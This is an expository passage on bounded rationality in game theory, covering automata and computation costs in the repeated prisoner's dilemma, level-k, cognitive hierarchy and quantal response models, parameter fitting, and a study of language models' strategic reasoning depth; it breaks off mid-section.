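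If both caps grow exponentially at a high enough rate, the ordinary equilibria return and both players defect throughout. An automaton with 2<sup>100</sup> − 1 states, about 10<sup>30</sup>, can distinguish every sequence of moves its opponent could make before each of the 100 rounds, so a cap of that size rules out no strategy.

These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that players will choose it. In *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, Neyman shows that, under suitable caps, the equilibrium payoffs of long games approach every feasible combination that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes range from constant defection to nearly constant cooperation, so knowing the cap alone gives a forecaster very little help in predicting how the players will behave.

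Limits on memory also matter in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, a player with *n* states can pick a random sequence of *n* heads and tails and repeat it forever. To exploit the repetition, an opponent has to remember the sequence, and there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, about a million when *n* is 20. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that, as *n* grows, an opponent with more states gets no lasting advantage unless its number of states grows exponentially in *n*, so having twice as many states helps little when *n* is large.

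### Charging for computation

In Halpern and Pass's model, players can choose any Turing machine and are charged for whatever resource the modeller thinks matters, such as running time, memory or program length. The charge can depend on the input, because some inputs take much longer to process than others. In one example, a player is asked whether a large number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000 and declining to answer pays $1. In ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however large the number is. But if the computation costs more than $1, the player does better by declining.

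The same framework makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium strategy in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Halpern and Pass subtract a fixed amount from a player's payoff if its machine uses any memory. Each machine receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and is penalized no more than unconditional cooperation. This removes the incentive to stop punishing defection. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. The payoff in round *m* is multiplied by *δ*<sup>*m*</sup>, with *δ* between 0.5 and 1.

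Defecting only in the last of *N* rounds gains 2*δ*<sup>*N*</sup> but requires memory to track the round number. If the charge for that memory is at least 2*δ*<sup>*N*</sup> and the game lasts more than two rounds, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. With 100 rounds and *δ* = 0.95, a charge of 0.012 is enough. A machine without memory could defect at random, but it would probably defect before the last round and lose at least 6 points in the following round, before discounting.

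If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit-for-tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. A planner that can easily keep count of the rounds can therefore take advantage of an opponent that finds counting hard. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the effort of counting stops people from defecting, the counter should change their behaviour.

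Charges for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's rock-paper-scissors example, the charge is 1 for a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for a machine that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much as any mixture before charges, and its charge is 1 lower, so neither player will randomise. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

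How much this matters depends on the extra charge for randomising. When both players choose each move a third of the time, every move earns 0 on average before the charge, so a player who switches to a fixed move gains the amount of the extra charge. If the charge is 1 point, switching gains as much as winning a round, but if it is 0.01, equal mixing is still an approximate equilibrium with an epsilon of 0.01.

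Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if players are not penalised for randomising and choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, with finitely many possible inputs. In long games, how much randomness is available can matter as well as the penalty for using it. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) reports that equilibrium play in repeated two-player zero-sum games uses randomness in proportion to the number of rounds.

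A player can need fewer resources when the opponent has limited computation. In Halpern and Pass's example, a tennis player deciding whether to serve left or right can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random input into a long sequence that no observer with limited computing power can predict much better than chance. If the effort of trying to predict the serves outweighs the small advantage it would bring the receiver, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver doesn't try. Such generators exist only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

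### Charges that leave equilibria intact

Ben-Sasson and colleagues assign a fixed cost to each pure strategy. A mixed strategy costs the average of its parts, so mixing adds no cost of its own. In their main example, two players are preparing for a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. The table gives White's chance of winning, followed by the expected earnings of White and Black after costs.

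| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 55%; $45,000, $35,000 | 13%; $3,000, $37,000 |
| White buys B | 93%; $43,000, −$3,000 | 51%; $1,000, −$1,000 |

Upgrading from program A to program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, whichever program Black uses. That gain is worth $38,000 to White, but the upgrade costs $40,000. For Black, the upgrade is worth $42,000. So White buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87% of the time, even though White has the advantage when both use the same program. A forecaster who ignored the prices would expect both to buy B and White to win 51% of the time.

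When the players in a two-player zero-sum game have costs, their net payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that the game still has an equilibrium. They imagine that each player pays its cost to the opponent, which makes the game zero-sum again. This doesn't change either player's best response, because a player can't affect how much it receives. Linear programming can therefore find the equilibrium, and standard learning methods that converge in zero-sum games also converge in the game with costs.

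Suppose that choosing paper in rock-paper-scissors reduces either player's payoff by 0.3. In equilibrium, both players choose rock about 43% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 23%. Paper is as common as it was without the penalty, because the opponent now plays more rock and less scissors, which makes paper worth choosing despite the penalty. A forecaster who simply predicted that players would choose the penalized action less often would be wrong.

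Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove a similar result for potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own strategy. Traffic is an example, since each driver tries to avoid congestion. Drivers who also dislike routes with many turns still settle into an equilibrium if they keep taking turns switching to better routes.

Both results require each player's cost to depend only on its own strategy. They don't cover a player who rents computing time by the minute if the opponent's moves affect how long the player's program runs.

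### Agents that learn within their limits

A learning agent may be unable to play some strategies, for example because it treats different situations as the same. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) ask whether such agents can still reach an equilibrium. They define a restricted equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching to another strategy it can play. If no such equilibrium exists, agents that keep learning best responses to each other can never settle on fixed strategies.

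In rock-paper-scissors, two players who can't randomise have no restricted equilibrium. A one-shot game always has one if each player's available strategies form a convex set, meaning that a player who can use two strategies can also use any blend of them. Convex sets don't guarantee a restricted equilibrium in games that move between situations. Bowling and Veloso construct a zero-sum game in which each player must use the same move probabilities in every situation. One player's best response is always to stick to a single move, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

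They prove that a restricted equilibrium exists in each of these cases:

- Each player can set its move probabilities separately in every situation, within a convex set for each, and later payoffs count for less.
- The players' strategy sets are convex, and their moves don't affect which situation comes next.
- Only one player's moves affect the next situation. That player meets the first condition, and the others have convex strategy sets.
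- All players receive the same payoffs.

Bowling and Veloso expect most of the shortcuts that make learning practical to fail the first condition. A program that controls thousands of situations with a few adjustable numbers can't change its behaviour in one situation without changing it in others. An equilibrium is then no longer guaranteed to exist, but equilibria aren't necessarily rare among such programs.

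Bowling and Veloso also tested a learning algorithm in rock-paper-scissors, with one player forced to choose paper half the time. Both players' strategies converged to the restricted equilibrium, where the limited player chose rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth, and the unrestricted player earned 1/6 of a point a round. If the limited player had split its other moves evenly, the unrestricted player could have earned 1/4 of a point a round by always choosing scissors. A planner that knows about an opponent's limit should therefore expect the opponent to adjust its other choices to compensate.

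A restriction never helps the restricted player in zero-sum games or games with shared payoffs, but it can in other games. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the first can only go to Bach, the second does best to join them.

### What the forecast depends on

In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, whether punishment can sustain cooperation depends on what the modeller limits or charges for.

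| Limit | Can punishment sustain cooperation in every round? |
|---|---|
| None | No, each player would defect in round 100 |
| At most 99 states each | Yes, with grim trigger |
| Any charge per state | Not with grim trigger or tit-for-tat, because each player would drop its unused punishment |
| More than 2 points for using any memory, with the opponent's last move supplied free | Yes, with tit-for-tat |
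| The same, with the round number also supplied free | No, each player would defect in round 100 |

The result also depends on whether memory is measured in states or bits. A hundred states need only 7 bits of storage, and grim trigger needs 1. Defecting in the last round therefore takes 6 more bits and gains 2 points, so a per-bit charge has to exceed about 0.33 points to deter it. Counting to a million takes only 20 bits, so forgetting the round number is an implausible reason for ordinary software to cooperate. A language model may have the round number in its prompt, but experiments are needed to find out how it behaves in the last round.

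The simulation study *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* found the same sensitivity. It used a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful strategies, to evolve automata for a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The automata mostly defected at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when automata were penalized for their size, but not when they were penalized for switching states often.

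The kind of machine can matter as well as its size. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a simple type of neural network, and shows by example that each can play strategies the other can't. A limit on the number of states may therefore poorly describe an agent built from a neural network.

This flexibility makes it easy to explain behaviour after the fact. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they can justify any computable strategy by assigning high enough costs to all the alternatives. They reply that the cost of switching does lead people to keep strategies they know are not optimal. That is a fair defence of including such costs, but a forecaster still has to measure them before seeing what the agent does. For a program, the forecaster may have access to computing bills and memory limits. A bill affects the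 program's choices only if its developers trained or selected it to keep costs down. Otherwise, it is better to model the program as having a fixed limit on its resources.

A harder problem is that these models include the cost of running a machine but not the cost of choosing one. Rubinstein explicitly leaves out the cost of working out the best rule. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know what every machine costs and which is best, and say the assumption suits players with enough experience of the game. But finding the best machine can be a hard computation, so an agent too limited to play a best response may also be too limited to choose the best machine.

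Halpern and Pass suggest starting a player with a few machines it understands and letting it give up some utility to think of others. They leave open what an optimal choice would mean for a player that hasn't worked out its probabilities and payoffs. A forecaster can more simply compare only the programs the agent's developers could realistically have considered, as in the chess example.

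## Choosing a model of a limited opponent

A forecaster who can't work out an agent's best response, or doesn't expect the agent to find it, needs another way to predict its moves. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, offers several models that describe a player's limits with a few numbers, which the forecaster can estimate from past choices. Researchers developed these models for people who play a game once, without a chance to learn, so human evidence can only suggest a starting point for modelling a software agent.

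The models allow for three kinds of failure. A player may reason only a few steps ahead, misjudge how far the others reason, or choose noisily among actions it has evaluated correctly.

### Limited depth of reasoning

Suppose a large group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be above 100, so the winning number can't be above 66.7. If everyone sees this and guesses no higher than 66.7, the winning number can't be above 44.4, and so on down to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

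The level-k model replaces this endless chain with a short one. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and modellers usually assume that it picks each action with equal probability. Each higher level best-responds to the level just below:

*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = BR(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the strategy of a level-*k* player and BR stands for best response. The number *k* is the player's strategic depth, the number of rounds of "they think that I think" reasoning it carries out. In the guessing game, random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. (A player's own guess also moves the average slightly, which this calculation ignores.)

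A level-3 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing to believe about a mixed group. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players know the others differ. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

*f*(*k*) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

A level-*k* player knows the relative numbers of players at each lower level but thinks that nobody reasons as deeply as it does. It therefore believes that the share of players at a lower level *h* is

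*g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + ... + *f*(*k* − 1)]

and best-responds to that mixture. With τ = 1.5, level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

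| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The remaining 7% of players are at level 4 or above. The two models' predictions differ most for these deep reasoners. In the level-k model, a level-10 player guesses 0.9, almost the equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy, deeper players have more accurate beliefs because they overlook fewer people. The whole group's average guess is about 33.5, so a very deep reasoner guesses about 22.3, the best reply to the group.

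Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because each extra step of thinking strains working memory, so fewer and fewer players should take each further step. In four of the five datasets they checked, letting the share of players at each level up to 7 vary freely improved the log likelihood by less than 1%.

### Why a guess of 0 loses

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round, nobody chose 0 and the guesses averaged 36.73, so the best guess was about 25.

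Suppose a planner expects everyone to play the equilibrium and guesses 0 alongside sixteen people whose guesses average 36.73. The planner's guess lowers the average to 34.6 and the winning number is 23.0, so anyone who guesses between 0 and 46 beats the planner. The planner understood the rules and did the arithmetic correctly, but guessing 0 is a best response only if the others also guess 0 or very close to it.

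About a quarter of the first guesses were near the level-2 value of 22.2, and almost half were near either 22.2 or the level-1 value of 33.3. No more than 10% were at level 3 or beyond. Nagel also ran versions with multipliers of one-half and four-thirds, in which the first guesses averaged 27.05 and 60.12. Random guesses would have had the same average in all three versions.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In the two-thirds game, guesses fell steadily, and by round 4 the median in each session was between 3 and 10. Nagel found that most players didn't learn to reason more deeply over these rounds. The most common depth was still 2 in every round when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A forecaster who watches such a game should therefore update the starting point to the latest average before raising the estimate of depth.

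### Noisy choice

A player at level 1 or above in the models so far never makes a mistake in carrying out its plan. Quantal response allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. In the usual version, called logit, a player chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = e<sup>λ*u*(*a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> e<sup>λ*u*(*b*)</sup>

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff it expects from *a* and the sum covers all its actions. The precision parameter, λ, sets how rare costly errors are. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response.

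In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate half the time has an expected payoff of 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. With two actions, the formula gives a probability of defecting of 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.5λ</sup>), which is 68% when λ is 0.5 and 95% when λ is 2.

The belief in this example was just an assumption. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds noisily and also has correct beliefs about the others' noisy behaviour. If the other player defects with probability *p*, defecting earns 2 − *p* more than cooperating, so *p* has to satisfy

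*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−λ(2 − *p*)</sup>)

The solution is a defection probability of about 66% when λ is 0.5 and 90% when λ is 2. Both are lower than before because each player now expects more defection and so loses less by cooperating instead of defecting.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy combines the two ideas. Players have Poisson-distributed depths and the same beliefs about lower levels as in the cognitive hierarchy, but they choose by the logit formula. If QR<sub>λ</sub> stands for that formula and π<sub>*k*</sub> for the behaviour of a level-*k* player, then

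π<sub>*k*</sub> = QR<sub>λ</sub>(Σ<sub>*h*<*k*</sub> *g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*) π<sub>*h*</sub>)

and the forecast for a randomly chosen player is the average of all the π<sub>*k*</sub>, weighted by *f*(*k*). With λ = 2 and τ = 1.12, level-0 players defect half the time, level-1 players 95% of the time and level-2 players 93%. The overall forecast is 80% defection.

| Model | Depth of reasoning | Beliefs about others | Choice |
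|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | Limited | All are exactly one level lower | Best response |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Limited | Right about lower levels, blind to equal or higher ones | Best response |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Unlimited | Correct | Noisy |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | Limited | As in the cognitive hierarchy | Noisy |

The approaches in the table are closely related. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. In its experiments, players' choices were noisy but responded to payoffs, players differed from one another, and in some games they underestimated others in this way.

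### Fitting the parameters

A forecaster usually estimates λ and τ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value, the model assigns a probability to every choice the players made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the estimate is the value that maximizes it.

Suppose ten similar agents each play the prisoner's dilemma once, and eight of them defect. If the model predicts defection with probability *p*, the likelihood is *p*<sup>8</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which is highest at *p* = 0.8. This corresponds to λ = 1.16 in a quantal response equilibrium. The likelihood is 0.0067 at that value, 0.0042 at λ = 0.5 and 0.0043 at λ = 2, so ten choices hardly distinguish a careless player from a fairly careful one. If 80 out of 100 agents defect, the likelihood at λ = 1.16 is more than 80 times the likelihood at either of the other values.

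Depth of reasoning can be estimated the same way. In a two-player guessing game, the lower guess always wins. For example, guesses of 30 and 60 average 45, so the target, two-thirds of the average, is 30. Every player at level 1 or above should therefore guess 0, and the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that a share 1 − e<sup>−τ</sup> of players will do so. If 60% of players guess 0, the best estimate of τ is 0.92.

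More data from the same game doesn't always help to choose between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, quantal cognitive hierarchy with λ = 2 and τ = 1.12 predicts 80% defection, and so does quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1.16, so no number of choices in that game could separate the two. Separating them takes data from other games, including some in which each depth of reasoning implies a different action.

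A model with more parameters usually fits the data it was tuned on better, whether or not it has captured anything real. The standard check is to fit the parameters on some games and measure the likelihood on the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, the forecaster splits the games into ten groups, predicts each group from the other nine and averages the results. Splitting by game matters because a planner usually needs to forecast a game it hasn't seen the agent play.

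### How the models compare on human data

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) reports the most thorough comparison of these models. It uses pooled data from ten published datasets, covering 142 two-player games and about 14,000 individual choices, and repeats tenfold cross-validation ten times with different splits.

Their main comparison covered level-k, Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium, noisy introspection and quantal level-k. In noisy introspection, each further step of reasoning about the other player is noisier than the last. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, has levels 0 to 2, a separate precision for levels 1 and 2, and a third precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players.

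In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that had zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so the theory would have had a likelihood of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that players choose at random. They also reported how well the theory would do using whichever equilibrium best matched the test data, though a real forecaster could not choose an equilibrium this way.

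Even so, quantal level-k predicted significantly better than this favourable version of Nash equilibrium in six of the ten source datasets. That version's estimated chance of a random choice was well over one half, so most of its forecast was noise. Neither limited depth nor noisy choice was enough alone. Quantal response equilibrium did better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in some datasets and worse in others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines limited depth with noisy choice, was the best of the original models overall.

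Wright and Leyton-Brown then tested 29 variants of quantal level-k to see which of its features improved its predictions. The table shows how many times more likely the held-out choices were under some of the models than under random choice.

| Model | Parameters | Likelihood relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10<sup>90</sup> |
| Quantal level-k, as Stahl and Wilson proposed it | 5 | 10<sup>108.7</sup> |
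| Quantal cognitive hierarchy with Poisson levels | 2 | 10<sup>110.5</sup> |
| Best-scoring variant, a quantal level-k model with levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 10<sup>113.5</sup> |

These numbers are so large because likelihoods multiply. If a model gives each of 1,000 choices 20% more probability than chance does, its total likelihood is about 10<sup>79</sup> times that of chance. The numbers show which model predicted better on this data, but not that any of the models can confidently predict what one person will do.

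Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model. It did better than the original five-parameter model, and its results varied much less across splits than those of the top-scoring model. They estimated a precision of λ = 0.20, with payoffs in cents, and τ = 1.12. At that precision, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 5 cents more and 88% of the time if it is worth 10 cents more.

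The comparison leaves out games with many actions. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) contains data on sixteen games that would have suited these models well. But each player had between 200 and 800 actions, and computing expected payoffs over as many as 640,000 outcomes per game was too slow. A planner modelling an agent with a large set of actions will have the same problem.

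### Who decides what level 0 does?

In these models, the behaviour predicted at every higher level depends on what level 0 does, which the modeller chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, if level-0 players favour rock, level-1 players choose paper and level-2 players choose scissors. If level-0 players favour paper, level-1 players choose scissors. A forecaster who sees an agent play scissors can therefore call it level 1 or level 2, depending on what they assume about level-0 players, who may not exist. If level-0 players choose each move equally often, the level-k model predicts equal mixing at every level, so the forecaster cannot infer the agent's level from its moves.

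A modeler can test the assumed starting point against data. Nagel compared a starting point of 50 with one of 100, which is where someone would start if they reasoned by ruling out impossible winning numbers. In the two-thirds game, the two starting points predict different guesses at each step, and players' guesses fitted 50 better. In the four-thirds game, starting from 100 would put every step at 100, which can't explain why guesses clustered at lower numbers.

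Wright and Leyton-Brown also found that, in quantal level-k, about 32% of people behaved like level-0 players, although many earlier studies had assumed that hardly anyone did. They take seriously the possibility that a large minority of people really don't reason about the other player, which would make level 0 more than a starting point for the reasoning. Describing level 0 with a richer rule than random choice improves predictions substantially, but a complicated enough rule could contain hidden reasoning about the opponent.

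Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) give a formal answer to that worry. They call a player strategic if its behaviour responds to its own payoffs and also responds when only the other players' payoffs change. They define a class of simple rules that reduce each outcome of the game to a single score, such as the total payoff to all players, and choose using only those scores. They prove that no rule in this class is strategic, so a modeller can use any of them for level 0 without building higher-level reasoning into it.

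The proof doesn't determine which rule to pick. For a program, though, a forecaster may be able to run an experiment based on the definition, changing only the opponent's payoffs and checking whether the program's choices change. If they do, the program may be reasoning about its opponent, or it may be following a level-0 rule that counts the opponent's payoffs, such as maximising the total payoff. If they don't, the program could be at level 0 or level 1, because a level-1 player who expects random play also ignores the opponent's payoffs.

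### Do the numbers carry over to other games?

Camerer and colleagues estimated a median τ of 1.61 across 24 sets of guessing-game data and suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for many other games. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to their pooled data and estimated τ between 0.70 and 0.76. In the four games with more than five actions per player, the median estimate was 0.22.

Part of this gap comes from the model. In the plain cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players are the only source of noise, so every careless choice lowers the estimated depth, τ. When quantal response accounts for some of the noise, the estimate for the same pooled data rises to 1.12. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use a τ estimated with one model in another.

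The two-player guessing game is a harder case for the cognitive hierarchy, which predicts that 78% of people will guess 0 when τ = 1.5. Camerer and colleagues report that people do guess 0 more often with two players than with three, but not nearly as often as the model predicts. Presumably many people who can take two-thirds of 50 don't notice that the lower number always wins. The model measures depth by the number of steps people take in reasoning about others, and assumes they do each step correctly, however hard it is.

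λ has a simpler problem, which is that it depends on the units of payoff. A λ of 0.20 for payoffs in cents becomes 20 for payoffs in dollars. For an agent that earns points with no cash value, there is no conversion rate, and the forecaster has to estimate λ from the agent's own choices.

The best evidence that the parameters carry over to new games is the cross-validation, because the models were tested on games not used to fit them. Several experiments have also found that people's apparent depth of reasoning is fairly stable across games. But these results are averages over many games, mostly with three actions per player, and a new game may be unlike any of them. Wright and Leyton-Brown offer their values as a starting point and say that fitting to the application is always better. Fitting is even more important when the opponent is software, since a language model, for example, could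 have a quite different depth and precision from the people in these experiments.

### Can these models be wrong?

A model that fits every possible observation is useless for forecasting. In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in a single game if the modeller can choose any distribution of errors.

The logit version is much more restrictive. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always has a higher payoff, so the logit formula never gives cooperation a probability above one half, whatever λ is. If an agent cooperates 70% of the time, either the model is wrong or the forecaster assumed the wrong payoffs. The agent may value the other player's payoff, or expect to meet the same player again. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models with a random level 0 also never give cooperation a probability above one half.

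Overfitting is a more practical danger. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model's rank on the training games matched its rank on the test games only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter variant ranked fifth in training and fourteenth in testing. Fitted parameters can also fail to measure what they are supposed to. In the five-parameter quantal level-k model, level-2 players seemed to think that level-1 players were about a third as precise as level-1 players really were. This could be a real misjudgement, but Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that it appeared because the model had no parameter for level-2 players expecting to meet some level-0 players too. In the plain level-k model, errors and level-0 play are so hard to tell apart that the share of level-0 players could be anywhere from 1% to 42%.

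### When equilibrium is the better forecast

Experience is the most common reason to expect equilibrium play. In Nagel's four-thirds game, where guesses rise towards 100, 68% of people chose exactly 100 by the fourth round. But experience may not be enough if play converges slowly. In the two-thirds game, the equilibrium guess of 0 was still not the best guess in round 4, although it would have been much closer to winning than in round 1.

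Some games produce near-equilibrium behaviour the first time people play them. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and entering is profitable only if the number of entrants doesn't exceed demand. If there is room for 30% of the players, about 30% enter in equilibrium. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, half of the level-0 players enter. Level-1 players expect too many entrants and stay out, level-2 players expect too few and enter, and players at higher levels stay out, so 36% enter in total. The mistakes at different levels largely cancel out, so a forecaster who only needs the total can use equilibrium without estimating players' levels.

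Equilibrium also works well when limited players can reach it in one or two steps. Camerer and colleagues prove that once players at some level choose an equilibrium action without randomising, players at every higher level choose it too. If there are also few level-0 players, the level-based forecast is close to the equilibrium forecast. A software agent may play an equilibrium for a more direct reason, because its developer built it around an equilibrium solver. This is most plausible in two-player zero-sum games, where linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.

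However, an equilibrium prediction that succeeds in one game may fail in a similar one. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt collected ten games in which people played close to equilibrium, then changed each one slightly in a way that moved play far from it. A forecaster who can't tell whether an agent will play close to equilibrium can compromise by using an extended version of Stahl and Wilson's model, which adds a type of player who follows the equilibrium strategy. The forecaster can then estimate from the agent's choices how much weight to give that type.

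## How language-model agents depart from best responses

Many agents now run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can write out their reasoning before they act. Such an agent can fall short of a best response by reasoning too few or too many steps about its opponent, holding a wrong belief about what the opponent will do, or choosing a poor action given its belief. A forecaster needs to know which error an agent makes, because better information about the opponent helps an agent with wrong beliefs but not one that ignores its beliefs.

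### Games that reveal depth

A move reveals an agent's strategic depth only if every other depth would have led to a different move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) formalizes this requirement. If *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the move of a level-*k* player, a game distinguishes levels 0 to *K* when *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>*j*</sub> for any two different levels *i* and *j* in that range.

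In many familiar games, a player's choice doesn't reveal how many steps the player reasoned. In the prisoner's dilemma every level above 0 defects, and in the two-player guessing game every level above 0 guesses 0. Zhang and Sarkar's counterexample is a simplified version of a bargaining game from *K-Level Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study of language models. Two players each claim part of a pool of items and get what they claim only if the claims don't overlap. Suppose the pool is three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and one hat. A level-1 player claims the remaining book and hat. A level-2 player expects that claim and claims the rest, which is again two books and one hat. An observer can't tell from this claim whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

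Zhang and Sarkar built four games that meet the requirement, three by adapting existing games and one, the ring, that is new.

| Game | Rules | Moves at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 points and receive them, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for asking exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, ..., 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12; both players pay their bids, the higher bid wins and a tie splits the prize | 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 |
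| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a pot of 20; if the demands total more than 20, the lower one earns 80% of its amount and the other earns nothing | 20, 19, 18, ..., 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then 20 again |

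In the first three games, the moves change by a constant step, except for the last one in the Nash demand game. A model could therefore work out the first step and repeat it without computing any more best responses. This shortcut fails in the ring, where a model that kept subtracting 3 would play 8 at level 4 instead of the correct 18.

### When the prompt describes the opponent

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer how the opponent reasons. The table gives the percentage of replies at exactly the correct level, first for the described opponent and then for the inferred one.

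| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description of their opponent, three of the four models answered correctly most of the time, even at reasoning depths well beyond those found in experiments with people. Gemma was less accurate at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet 4.6 did well up to level 4, but above that it consistently stopped one level short, although each step it took was a correct best response.

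The wording of the prompt may have caused Sonnet's error. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the reasoning in nested sentences ("they assume you are a basic strategist who..."), while for higher levels it gave the level as a number. The error begins exactly where the wording changes, and Zhang and Sarkar say their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. Giving a low level as a number, or describing a high one in nested sentences, would separate the two.

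An agent that reasons one level short of the best response can lose much of its payoff. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60, and the best response, 58, earns 82 points. A player one level short expects the opponent to ask for 62, so it asks for 60 and earns 60, less than the 70 it would have earned by ignoring the opponent and asking for the maximum. In the Nash demand game, a level-5 opponent demands 15, and the best response, 14, earns 11.2. Demanding 15, which is one level short, earns nothing, while demanding 13, which is one level too deep, still earns 10.4. Zhang and Sarkar also count replies within one level of the target, and on that measure Sonnet scores at least 91% in every game. Payoffs are a better measure for a planner, because errors of the same size in opposite directions can reduce the payoff by very different amounts.

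### When the model must infer the opponent from its moves

The second figures in the table show that accuracy stays high in the modified 11–20 game but falls to 10–18% in the all-pay auction and below 3% in the Nash demand game. Much of this pattern probably comes from the scoring.

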